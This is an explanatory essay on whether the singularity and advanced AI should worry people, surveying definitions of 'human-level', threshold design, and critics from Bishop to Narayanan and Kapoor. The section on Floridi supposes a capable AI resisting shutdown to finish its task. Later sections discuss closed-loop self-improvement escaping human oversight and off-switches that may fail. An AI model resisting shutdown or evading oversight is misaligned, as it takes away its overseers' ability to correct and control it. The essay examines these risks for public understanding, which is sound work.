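# Whether advanced AI and the singularity should worry us, and what human-level benchmark would justify it

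## What "singularity", "human-level" and "threshold" mean in this argument

Computer programs have beaten the world champions at chess and Go. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. People outside the field who follow such news often ask whether they should worry about where it leads and, if it is too early to worry, what a machine would have to do to justify it.

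Specialists disagree partly about facts, such as how fast AI systems are improving, but a good deal of their disagreement comes from the terms they use. "The singularity" is the event that some people fear. "Human-level" describes the achievement that many expect shortly before it. A "threshold" is a level of machine performance that people take to justify concern or action. Each term has more than one meaning, and an argument can seem to succeed merely because someone has switched meanings partway through.

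### The singularity

The singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. Writers usually attribute it to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. The core of this idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which argues that a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a better one.

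The word "singularity" has a separate origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s of "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction author, quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whether it came from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The futurist Ray Kurzweil took up the term in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, and added that people would merge with their machines.

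In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun, but they meant different things by it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so in July, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Anthropic cofounder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, told the International Monetary Fund the same in October, but he mainly meant that AI is speeding up science to a pace people struggle to follow. The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the singularity to January 1. According to Kahn, their evidence was a surge in new businesses, including a doubling of incorporations through one Stripe product, and the founders conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". People could still foresee and steer events during a boom in company formation,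 or even in theorems, but not during the singularity Vinge describes.

In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2006) illustrates the fear by imagining a laboratory that builds a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaves it running while the staff celebrate. If the machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, then by noon on Monday it has had 72 million hours, or more than 8,200 years, to decide what to do next. Kuipers thought it would more likely have gone mad from boredom, so he was not very worried. The story also requires a machine with the full range of human abilities, since a chess program left running over the same weekend would only play chess.

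### Level and breadth

A machine's ability has a level, meaning how well it does a task, and a breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can do. A system that is good at only one kind of task is narrow, however good it is at that task. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does long division better than any person and can do almost nothing else. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, though definitions differ in the breadth, level and autonomy they require.

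*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by performance and classes them as narrow or general. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems. It classes the chatbots of 2023 as general systems at the lowest grade for AI, roughly the level of an unskilled person. It classes calculator software as no AI, so outperforming everybody at one task does not guarantee a system an AI grade.

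Two columns are arguably too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argued that breadth also comes in degrees and proposed five of them. The objection matters for language models, which attempt almost anything but are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person, points out that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives, because current models already exceed people in many respects. Calling a whole system "human-level" therefore describes its weaker abilities and leaves open how strong the others are.

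In people, level and breadth of ability tend to go together, so it is easy to infer one from the other. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, treats that inference as the more pressing danger, because people see a machine win at Go, assume it must be clever in other ways, and trust it outside its competence.

### What "human-level" leaves open

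Human-level performance means doing a task as well as people do. The phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies which people, which tasks, under what conditions and how reliably. In medical diagnosis, for example, researchers have compared machines with doctors many times, and the results depend on each of these choices.

Whether an AI counts as "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with. In October 2026 Microsoft announced results in the journal *Science* for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right about 83% of the time, while doctors who could look things up were right about 36% of the time, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article. The doctors were generalists, as Revell noted in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026),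 and a patient with a rare disease would hope to see a specialist. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* summarizes an analysis of 83 studies of earlier, now obsolete models, whose average accuracy of 52.1% was level with that of non-expert doctors but 15.8 points below that of experts.

Researchers outside medicine face the same choice and make it in different ways:

- Morris and colleagues measured machines against adults who have the skill in question.
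- Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, proposed a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
- *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used professionals with about five years' experience.
- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing experiments, took the best attempt by any of the experts who tried each task.

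A representative sample of adults would presumably get almost none of the *New England Journal* cases right, so a machine could outscore 99% of those adults and still be a poor doctor. In practice, researchers often sample whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues complained in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

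The choice of tasks matters as much. Naming the disease is only part of a doctor's job, and The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options. Current systems also struggle with imaging and bedside examination, according to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*. Diagnosis may get disproportionate attention because it suits a benchmark, a fixed test that researchers use to score AI systems, often against a human score. A published case has a known answer, but it is much harder to grade whether a treatment was right for a frail patient who dislikes hospitals. The easiest tasks to grade are verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as formal proofs or code that comes with tests.

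*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to the conditions of many comparisons, which give doctors a written summary by another clinician and so make them compete on the machine's "home turf". It argues that such results don't show that AI has surpassed doctors, just as fast arithmetic doesn't show that calculators have replaced mathematicians. This criticism is fair for tests on written cases, but it has less force against a study in a Boston emergency department, reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In that study, a model outperformed two experienced physicians using only the health records and the limited information available to them at the time. Even there, somebody else had examined the patient and written the notes.

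Conditions include the machine's own equipment. 字母榜 describes a patient with leg weakness, bleeding gums and a history of stomach surgery. GPT-5, working alone, ordered tests and missed the cause. MAI-DxO, which has a single model play five doctors, one of whom must argue against the others, diagnosed scurvy. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, tools included, and giving people and machines the same instructions and access to tools. Carmakers call limits of this kind an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend an automated car to drive itself.

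That leaves reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, including attempts in rare or unfamiliar conditions. The human standard is imperfect. Misdiagnosis affects about one patient in nine, according to *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, and the professionals in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at short tasks but only 286 of 558 at longer ones. The misdiagnosis rate is not comparable with MAI-DxO's 83%, because ordinary patients are much easier to diagnose than the journal's puzzles. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a complex task. An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. A doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease can refer the patient, while a diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment without any sign that the case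 is beyond its ability.

One popular measure, the time horizon, includes a success rate in its definition. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The same system has a shorter horizon when the required rate is higher.

### What a threshold is for

Even if everyone agreed on the people, tasks, conditions and reliability that define "human-level", they could still disagree about whether reaching that level mattered, because they want to use the benchmark for different purposes.

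Some people want a threshold that helps them forecast, so they look for a warning sign, or "canary", an observable achievement that provides evidence that far more capable AI is near. The achievement itself can be harmless. A machine's proof of an old conjecture harms no one, but if a general-purpose model found the proof, its successors may soon do more consequential things. Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s was poor evidence that far more capable AI was near, because the program could only play chess.

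Others want the threshold to mark a level of capability that is dangerous in itself. A system that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be dangerous even if AI progress stopped the next day, and it might be little evidence of how close an intelligence explosion is. ABC News reported that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release a model called Mythos, warning that people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections. That concern applies whether or not Mythos matches people at other tasks.

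A threshold can also trigger an action that people have agreed on beforehand, such as delaying a release. The parties must be able to measure it without dispute, and it must come early enough for the action to help. The singularity would not work as a trigger, because Stripe's founders and Vinge would disagree on whether it had happened, and by Vinge's definition it would then be too late to act. AI developers try to both mark danger and trigger action with what they call dangerous-capability thresholds. These are levels of one specific ability, such as helping with weapons or automating AI research, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards.

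Any threshold can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the threshold is crossed but the danger is absent. Missile early-warning systems have reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, and according to the account in Communications of the ACM, the need for human approval prevented retaliation. A missed alarm occurs when the danger arrives before any threshold is crossed, or after a crossing that nobody recognized. Vinge expected the singularity to surprise even its makers, and imagined them protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic."

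Making a threshold easier to cross reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a precaution and *L* the loss it would prevent. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. Someone who thinks the loss is a thousand times the cost should act when *p* is above 0.1%, while someone who thinks it is ten times the cost should wait until *p* is above 10%. These two people can interpret the evidence in the same way and still disagree about whether to worry. The calculation ignores the fact that people stop listening after a few false alarms. It also doesn't provide a way to estimate *p*, and hindsight is a poor guide to that. Kuipers recalled the scientists at Los Alamos who thought the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere.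 He supposed that people in 2050 might laugh at the singularity in the same way, but added "perhaps not."

There are four positions on when advanced AI should worry us. Some critics think the singularity rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence and distracts people from the harm that unintelligent machines already do. Others would wait to worry until a machine has mastered a whole domain, such as driving, in all the conditions that people cope with. Many people who write safety policies watch for particular dangerous abilities, which a system might acquire while still being worse than people at many other things. The most worried think that we can't rely on any benchmark to give warning in time, and that we should prepare before a machine passes one.

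## The view that the singularity is not worth worrying about

Critics have dismissed the singularity for at least four separate reasons, and an objection to one usually doesn't answer the others. Few of these critics think AI is safe. They doubt that machines will improve themselves beyond human control, but several expect serious harm from machines much like those we already have.

### Computation without understanding

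In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a television interviewer that AI, once people had developed it, would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, answered that Hawking was wrong about the singularity, though right to fear for humanity. His argument against the singularity runs as follows:

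1. Machines can surpass people at everything only if a computer program can reproduce the whole of the human mind.
2. Running a program, however fast, does not produce consciousness, understanding or mathematical insight.
3. A "humanity gap" will therefore remain, and a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone.
4. So machines will never make people redundant, and the singularity will not happen.

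Bishop argues that programs cannot understand, using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program's instructions by hand to answer questions in Chinese. People outside read fluent replies, but Searle doesn't understand a word, and a computer following the same instructions would understand no more than he does.

Bishop's own argument about consciousness is called Dancing with Pixies. A computer running a program on a fixed input passes through a definite series of states. Over a limited time, a rock also passes through a series of states, which we can pair one by one with the computer's. If going through the series were enough to make the computer conscious, it would make the rock conscious too, along with everything else in the universe. Bishop finds that absurd and concludes that no computation is enough for consciousness.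 A common reply is that the computer would have responded appropriately to a different input, while the rock would not.

The physicist Roger Penrose's argument about mathematical insight rests on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system *F* that can express elementary arithmetic and whose rules a computer could follow, there is a true sentence *G*(*F*) that *F* cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that *G*(*F*) is true, so human insight can't consist in following the rules of any such system. But *G*(*F*) is true only if *F* is consistent, and mathematicians have no general way of seeing whether a complicated system is consistent. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked arguments of this kind at length.

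Even if the Chinese room and pixies arguments succeed, they concern what goes on inside a machine, while the singularity depends on what a machine can do. Searle's room gives perfect answers, so if it were asked how to design a better computer, its answers would be just as useful to the builders whether or not it understood them. That is enough for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Penrose's argument does imply a limit on performance, though a narrow one. The mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 show that a machine can solve open research problems without whatever Penrose thinks it lacks. They don't refute his argument, because a machine can prove many theorems without ever proving its own Gödel sentence.

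Bishop also asks why a robot with no goals of its own would set out to subjugate anyone, unless an engineer had programmed it to. His own examples suggest that machines could be dangerous without any such aim. In April 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon, each following its owner's rule and reacting to the other, raised the price of a scholarly book about flies to nearly $23.7 million. By then South Korea had installed armed robots under remote human control along its border with the North. Bishop feared that two increasingly autonomous robot armies could turn a minor incursion there into a nuclear confrontation. He calls this danger "Artificial Stupidity" and considers it a threat to humanity's existence.

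An essay published by Oxford University Press (2024) calls attributing thought to programs "simply a category mistake" that no amount of computing power could correct, but it grants that faster and more complex computation is potentially dangerous.

Bishop says he would change his mind about machine intelligence if someone answered all three arguments and built artificial systems whose brains and bodies interact fully with other bodies and with society. No test score could satisfy him, since the Chinese room would pass any conversational test. That is reasonable for a thesis about minds, but it makes the thesis useless for telling when a machine has become dangerous.

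### Machines with no will of their own

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks trying to prove that machines can never think is a waste of time, but he dismisses the singularity. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he compares the future of AI to a dark room, where we can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture.

Floridi made his fullest case in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). He argues that machines do more and more things better than people without understanding anything, much as a dishwasher washes dishes, and that nobody has any idea how to begin building a machine with a mind of its own. He says that fear of such a machine draws attention away from famine, poverty, environmental disasters and people's misuse of existing technology. He concludes that belief in the singularity is "irresponsibly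 distracting" and that the problem is "Humanity At Large".

He allows that superintelligence is logically possible, but he thinks this is no reason to worry. He contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", which is a serious possibility for someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being", which merely contains no contradiction. He also distrusts extrapolation. He quotes a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 and calculated that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years. Growth that looks exponential often flattens into an S-shaped curve. This is a fair warning about trends, but we can't tell from it where the curve will flatten, and AI could stop improving at a level far above ours.

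The absence of a will is less reassuring than Floridi suggests. He compares Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later, to kitchen paper, because it soaked up whatever nasty messages people sent it. Tay publicly denied the Holocaust without having any wish to do so. A more capable system can pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody intended. It might also resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from finishing the job.

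The complaint about distraction depends on the singularity being as implausible as Floridi says. He compares it to the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. If the probability is that low, any time spent on it is wasted, but a 1% chance of an enormous loss would clearly justify some attention. He offers no evidence that people who worry about superintelligence do less about poverty or misuse. His claim that nobody knows how to begin also dates from before language models could write programs or attempt proofs, and a large part of the dispute is now about whether those models are a beginning.

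Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, before July 16, 2018. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if one did, but none did. He kept the stake small because he also agrees with Turing that whether machines can think is a question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He has asked for evidence from computer science that superintelligence is plausible, but hasn't named an observation that would persuade him. This is a bigger problem for him than it would be for Bishop, because Floridi says that superintelligence is implausible given what we know, and such a judgment ought to change as we learn more. His view is not much easier to test than belief in the singularity, which he criticizes as impossible to refute.

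### Relying on machines that understand too little

Floridi worries about how people use machines, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about how much people would entrust to them. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he compared the singularity to an urban legend that is just plausible enough to pass on and has a pleasantly horrifying ending. He thought the idea distracted people from a much closer disaster that required no further breakthroughs.

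Dennett observed that each step in handing work over to machines makes sense by itself. Nobody does long arithmetic on paper when a calculator is at hand, and if a program diagnoses better than human experts, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. People also credit machines with more understanding than they have, as they did with the early chatbot Eliza, and so trust them with tasks the machines were never designed for. As people rely on machines, they lose the skills they stop using. Dennett concluded that we might give up control of our civilization through a series of sensible decisions, without any machine trying to take it. The real danger, he wrote, was clueless machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence."

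Results like those of Microsoft's diagnostic system have since strengthened the case for delegating work to AI, at least on paper. Dennett would have expected hospitals to adopt such a system and then gradually lose the ability to check it.

None of this rules out the singularity, which Dennett granted some plausibility. His argument is about which danger deserves attention first. Delegating to machines would also make a singularity more dangerous. If people have already handed over their power stations, hospitals and armies, and have forgotten how to run them, a machine that became far more capable would have less to overcome. The pressure to delegate that Dennett describes would give it authority without any effort on its part.

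Dennett doesn't say what would change his mind. This matters little for his warning, because anyone can check whether people overtrust machines or lose their skills. It is a bigger problem for his low opinion of the singularity, which rests on a description of machines as "basically clueless in almost all regards". That description was fair to Watson, the IBM system he had in mind, but it is harder to apply to a single model that writes software, diagnoses rare diseases and proves theorems. Someone who shares Dennett's view today should say how broad a machine's competence must become before the description no longer fits.

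### Ability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't deny that AI is becoming very capable, which makes their position harder to overturn with news of a breakthrough. They set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. Their argument is about pace and control:

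1. AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. In between, companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt.
3. Most of the obstacles at these stages lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.
4. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities grow quickly, and people will have time to steer it.

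In medicine, for example, an AI might find a promising drug quickly, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation and partly because researchers have to find out whether the drug harms people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan defended the general idea in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

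They distinguish between having access to a technology and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists immediately because machines would obviously overtake them. Nine years later, Prospect reported, the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. One rich hospital may not be typical, and Hinton has withdrawn the forecast.

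The most telling evidence from 2026 comes from software, where adoption has been fast. In a September note on how much of its work Anthropic had automated, Narayanan recalled that people had expected output to explode and software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. His explanation is that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, which leaves them the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He thinks the same may be true of research. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone consults the same few models and ends up with similar ideas.

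Other developments fit less well. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with their best-known opponents, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. Both camps thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's October papers contradicted that forecast within a year. But the argument about power doesn't depend on the forecast, which was about what AI can do.

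A more serious difficulty is that the obstacles are weakest in AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin. An AI company can use its own new model immediately, without waiting for patients, regulators or customers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that truly general AI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it has to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites a trial in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Neither point rules out rapid progress in the parts of AI research that need only computers.

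Slow adoption also gives little protection against people who don't wait for approval. A criminal can try a model on the day of its release, even if a hospital spends years deciding whether to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by proposing resilience, meaning defenses that limit the damage whatever attackers use, and they count on defenders having AI too. This may work for cyberattacks, but the argument from slow adoption can't show that it will. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly.

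Narayanan and Kapoor are more forthcoming than the other critics about what would prove them wrong:

- In the joint statement they agreed that their view would have failed, or lost its usefulness, if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. They meant AI that learns, adapts and works autonomously at least as well as the best people.
- They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A machine that merely drew level with the best forecasters would leave the prediction standing, and one that pulled clearly ahead would refute it.
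- According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his evaluation. He still called the framework correct in July 2026, so he presumably thinks that no assistant has met this standard.
- Their 2025 guide concedes in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI.

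The condition about strong AGI would be a poor warning sign, because by the time companies had deployed such systems widely enough to settle the argument, it would be too late to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor seem aware of this problem, since they planned to turn their tests of AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They regard such abilities as necessary but not always sufficient for a large effect on the world.

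### Doubting the explosion but not the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved closer to the people who worry about self-improvement. In 2025 they said they had barely discussed it because they did not expect it to produce superintelligence. In a keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had founded a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement.

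Narayanan still doubts that AI self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, as believers in the singularity expect, but he now considers it a danger in itself if it becomes fully automated. He argues that people can oversee AI research without checking every task, as long as they take part at enough points. A closed loop, in which AI develops AI without them, could end that oversight. He considers this loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses.

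Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, both camps agreed in the joint statement that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that we should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and called for independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting what AI systems can do will help to keep them under control even if alignment fails, while *AI 2027* expects such restrictions to stop working as the systems become increasingly superhuman.

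Doubts about timing don't remove the need for a plan. In a debate published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* team, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet the two agreed that their probabilities were not far apart and that civilization needs a sensible plan.

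## The view that worry should wait until a machine masters a whole domain in all conditions

Someone can agree that civilization needs a plan for advanced AI and still think it is too early to make one. On this view, we should start worrying when a machine masters a whole domain, such as driving or medicine, in all the conditions that people cope with. Until then, impressive results on narrower tests shouldn't alarm anyone.

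The main reason for setting such a demanding benchmark is that easier ones have misled people before. In the 1950s, a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In Stanford HAI's 2020 interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, recalled people concluding from this that human-level intelligence must be just around the corner. Expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, later raised similar hopes. Etzioni thought people were making the same mistake about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. His example is weaker now that GPT-3's successors write software and prove new theorems, but the earlier predictions were still wrong.

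The roboticist Rodney Brooks blames such false alarms on confusing performance with competence. If a stranger tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone could eat one. The image-labeling programs described in his *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) makes the same point about chess programs, which beat every human player but couldn't teach a pupil why one kind of move is better than another. Chatbots can now answer the Frisbee questions and discuss chess strategy, so these examples are out of date, but the distinction still applies to whatever machines do next.

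### What rare cases reveal

A test that covers only ordinary conditions can't show whether a system would cope outside the test. Rare cases are more informative because nobody has prepared the system for them. A reader of Brooks's 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed* offered an example. A 16-year-old on a first solo drive sees a soccer ball roll into the road from a lawn where children are playing, and brakes in case a child runs after it. In winter, the same driver sees a snowball of about the same size roll out from a lawn where children are making snowmen, and drives over it. The driver may never have practiced either case, but knows enough about children, balls and snow to get both right.

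In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) described an incident outside his house, on a steep hill in San Francisco. A FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of the truck, and an empty Waymo robotaxi coming downhill tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, and it tried twice more to get past. He thought any human driver would have realized that the truck was staying put and turned around. The car eventually turned around, and he inferred that a remote worker had told it to.

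AI researchers disagree about whether a car needs a teenager's general knowledge to handle such cases. Another reader of Brooks's 2019 post quoted Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, who thought that data from half a million Teslas should cover every possible case, and François Chollet, then at Google, who thought that no realistic amount of data could. If Zaremba is right, a car could pass the driving benchmark because its makers had collected an example of nearly everything, which would be weak evidence of general intelligence. Passing would be much stronger evidence if Chollet is right.

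### Brooks's argument from driving

Brooks wrote the 2019 post soon after Elon Musk predicted that within a year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive themselves with nobody paying attention. Brooks predicted, correctly, that the number of truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 would be zero. By "truly driverless" he meant that there was no safety driver, and he required the taxis to carry paying members of the public to destinations of their choice, in ordinary traffic. He then drew a conclusion about AI in general:

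1. An AGI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. A self-driving car does not need general intelligence, so driving is a lower bound on what an AGI can do, and Brooks thinks a very low one.
3. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and then ran a rival company, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years", or by about 2049 to 2069.
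4. AGI is therefore at least that far away, and probably much further.
5. By the time it arrives the world will have changed so much that we can't say anything sensible now about the threat it might pose.

One reader asked whether an AGI would have to drive. Brooks answered that a system that can't do what people can be taught to do is less general than a person, so it isn't an AGI. Under that definition, the ordering in the first two steps is sound, because the date when AGI arrives (*G*) can't be earlier than the date when machines can drive wherever people can (*D*).

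But the two dates could be close together. After specialized driving systems had struggled for decades, a general system might learn to drive in a few weeks, as a teenager does. The argument also works in reverse, since someone with good evidence that AGI was ten years away could conclude that Urmson was too pessimistic about cars.

Urmson's forecast is the weakest part of the argument, because it was partly about how quickly driverless cars would spread. In an interview that a reader quoted to Brooks, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the early cars would work only in limited areas, and that Urmson clearly thought full autonomy, on any road at any time, was decades away. But replacing the cars people already own would take up some of those decades. Brooks had pointed out in 2017 that many of the ordinary cars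 then on sale would still be in use in 2040.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks warned that people make bad predictions when they confuse how long research takes with how long deployment takes. His own argument arguably makes this mistake, since it draws a conclusion about what AI will be able to do from a forecast about the spread of driverless cars. Brooks puts little weight on exact dates. In a survey of experts he gave 2200 as his estimate for AGI, and he later changed it to 2300, a date he said he chose to show how inane such predictions are.

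### Etzioni's canaries

Brooks uses driving mainly to reassure people. Etzioni wanted signs that could also alarm them. He told Stanford HAI that he had grown tired of speculation about whether superintelligence might be five years away, since nobody can prove that it isn't, and wanted an empirical test. Early in 2020 he published an article proposing four "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, reprints the article in full. The canaries were:

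- Machines that formulate their own learning problems. A teenager who wants independence decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking needs work, and tries a different angle. In machine learning as Etzioni described it, people chose the problem, labeled the data and defined success, and the machine did only the "last mile" of finding statistical patterns.
- Fully self-driving cars. Etzioni thought companies should deploy limited ones as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count only human-level driving as a warning.
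- AI doctors. Reading scans better than people do would not be enough. The system would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, including in circumstances that nobody had anticipated.
- Limited versions of the Turing test. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. A substantive conversation on a rich topic would count as a warning.

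Etzioni left out the full Turing test because a machine that passed a careful version would already have reached human level. He left out Go and poker because people had framed the problems and designed the solutions. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, Etzioni called it "a human victory". He compared machine learning to baby penguins, which eat fish their parents have caught and chewed. As evidence, he noted that AlphaZero, which learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, had barely broadened its scope since 2017.

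Etzioni's reason for excluding games suggests judging any new result by how much work people would have to redo to get the same success on a different task. They would have had to redo nearly all of it for AlphaGo, but much less for a language model that can both write software and discuss a diagnosis, so Etzioni's reason for dismissing Go doesn't necessarily apply to the achievements of 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has since proposed a list of ten tasks, which also tests breadth.

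### Objections to waiting

The LessWrong rebuttal accepts much of Etzioni's list, agreeing that game-playing is weak evidence and that AI doctors or machines that set their own learning problems would mean human-level AI was close. Its main objection is to Etzioni's claim that once a canary collapsed, we would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. If human-level AI is close by then, there may not be much time.

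Waiting for the warning sign is safe only if the time between the sign and the danger is at least as long as the time we need to prepare. Etzioni assumed that the danger would come long after the sign and that preparation would be quick. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argues that preparation could take many years, because simple off-switches and rules are unlikely to control a very capable system. Neither side measured either period.

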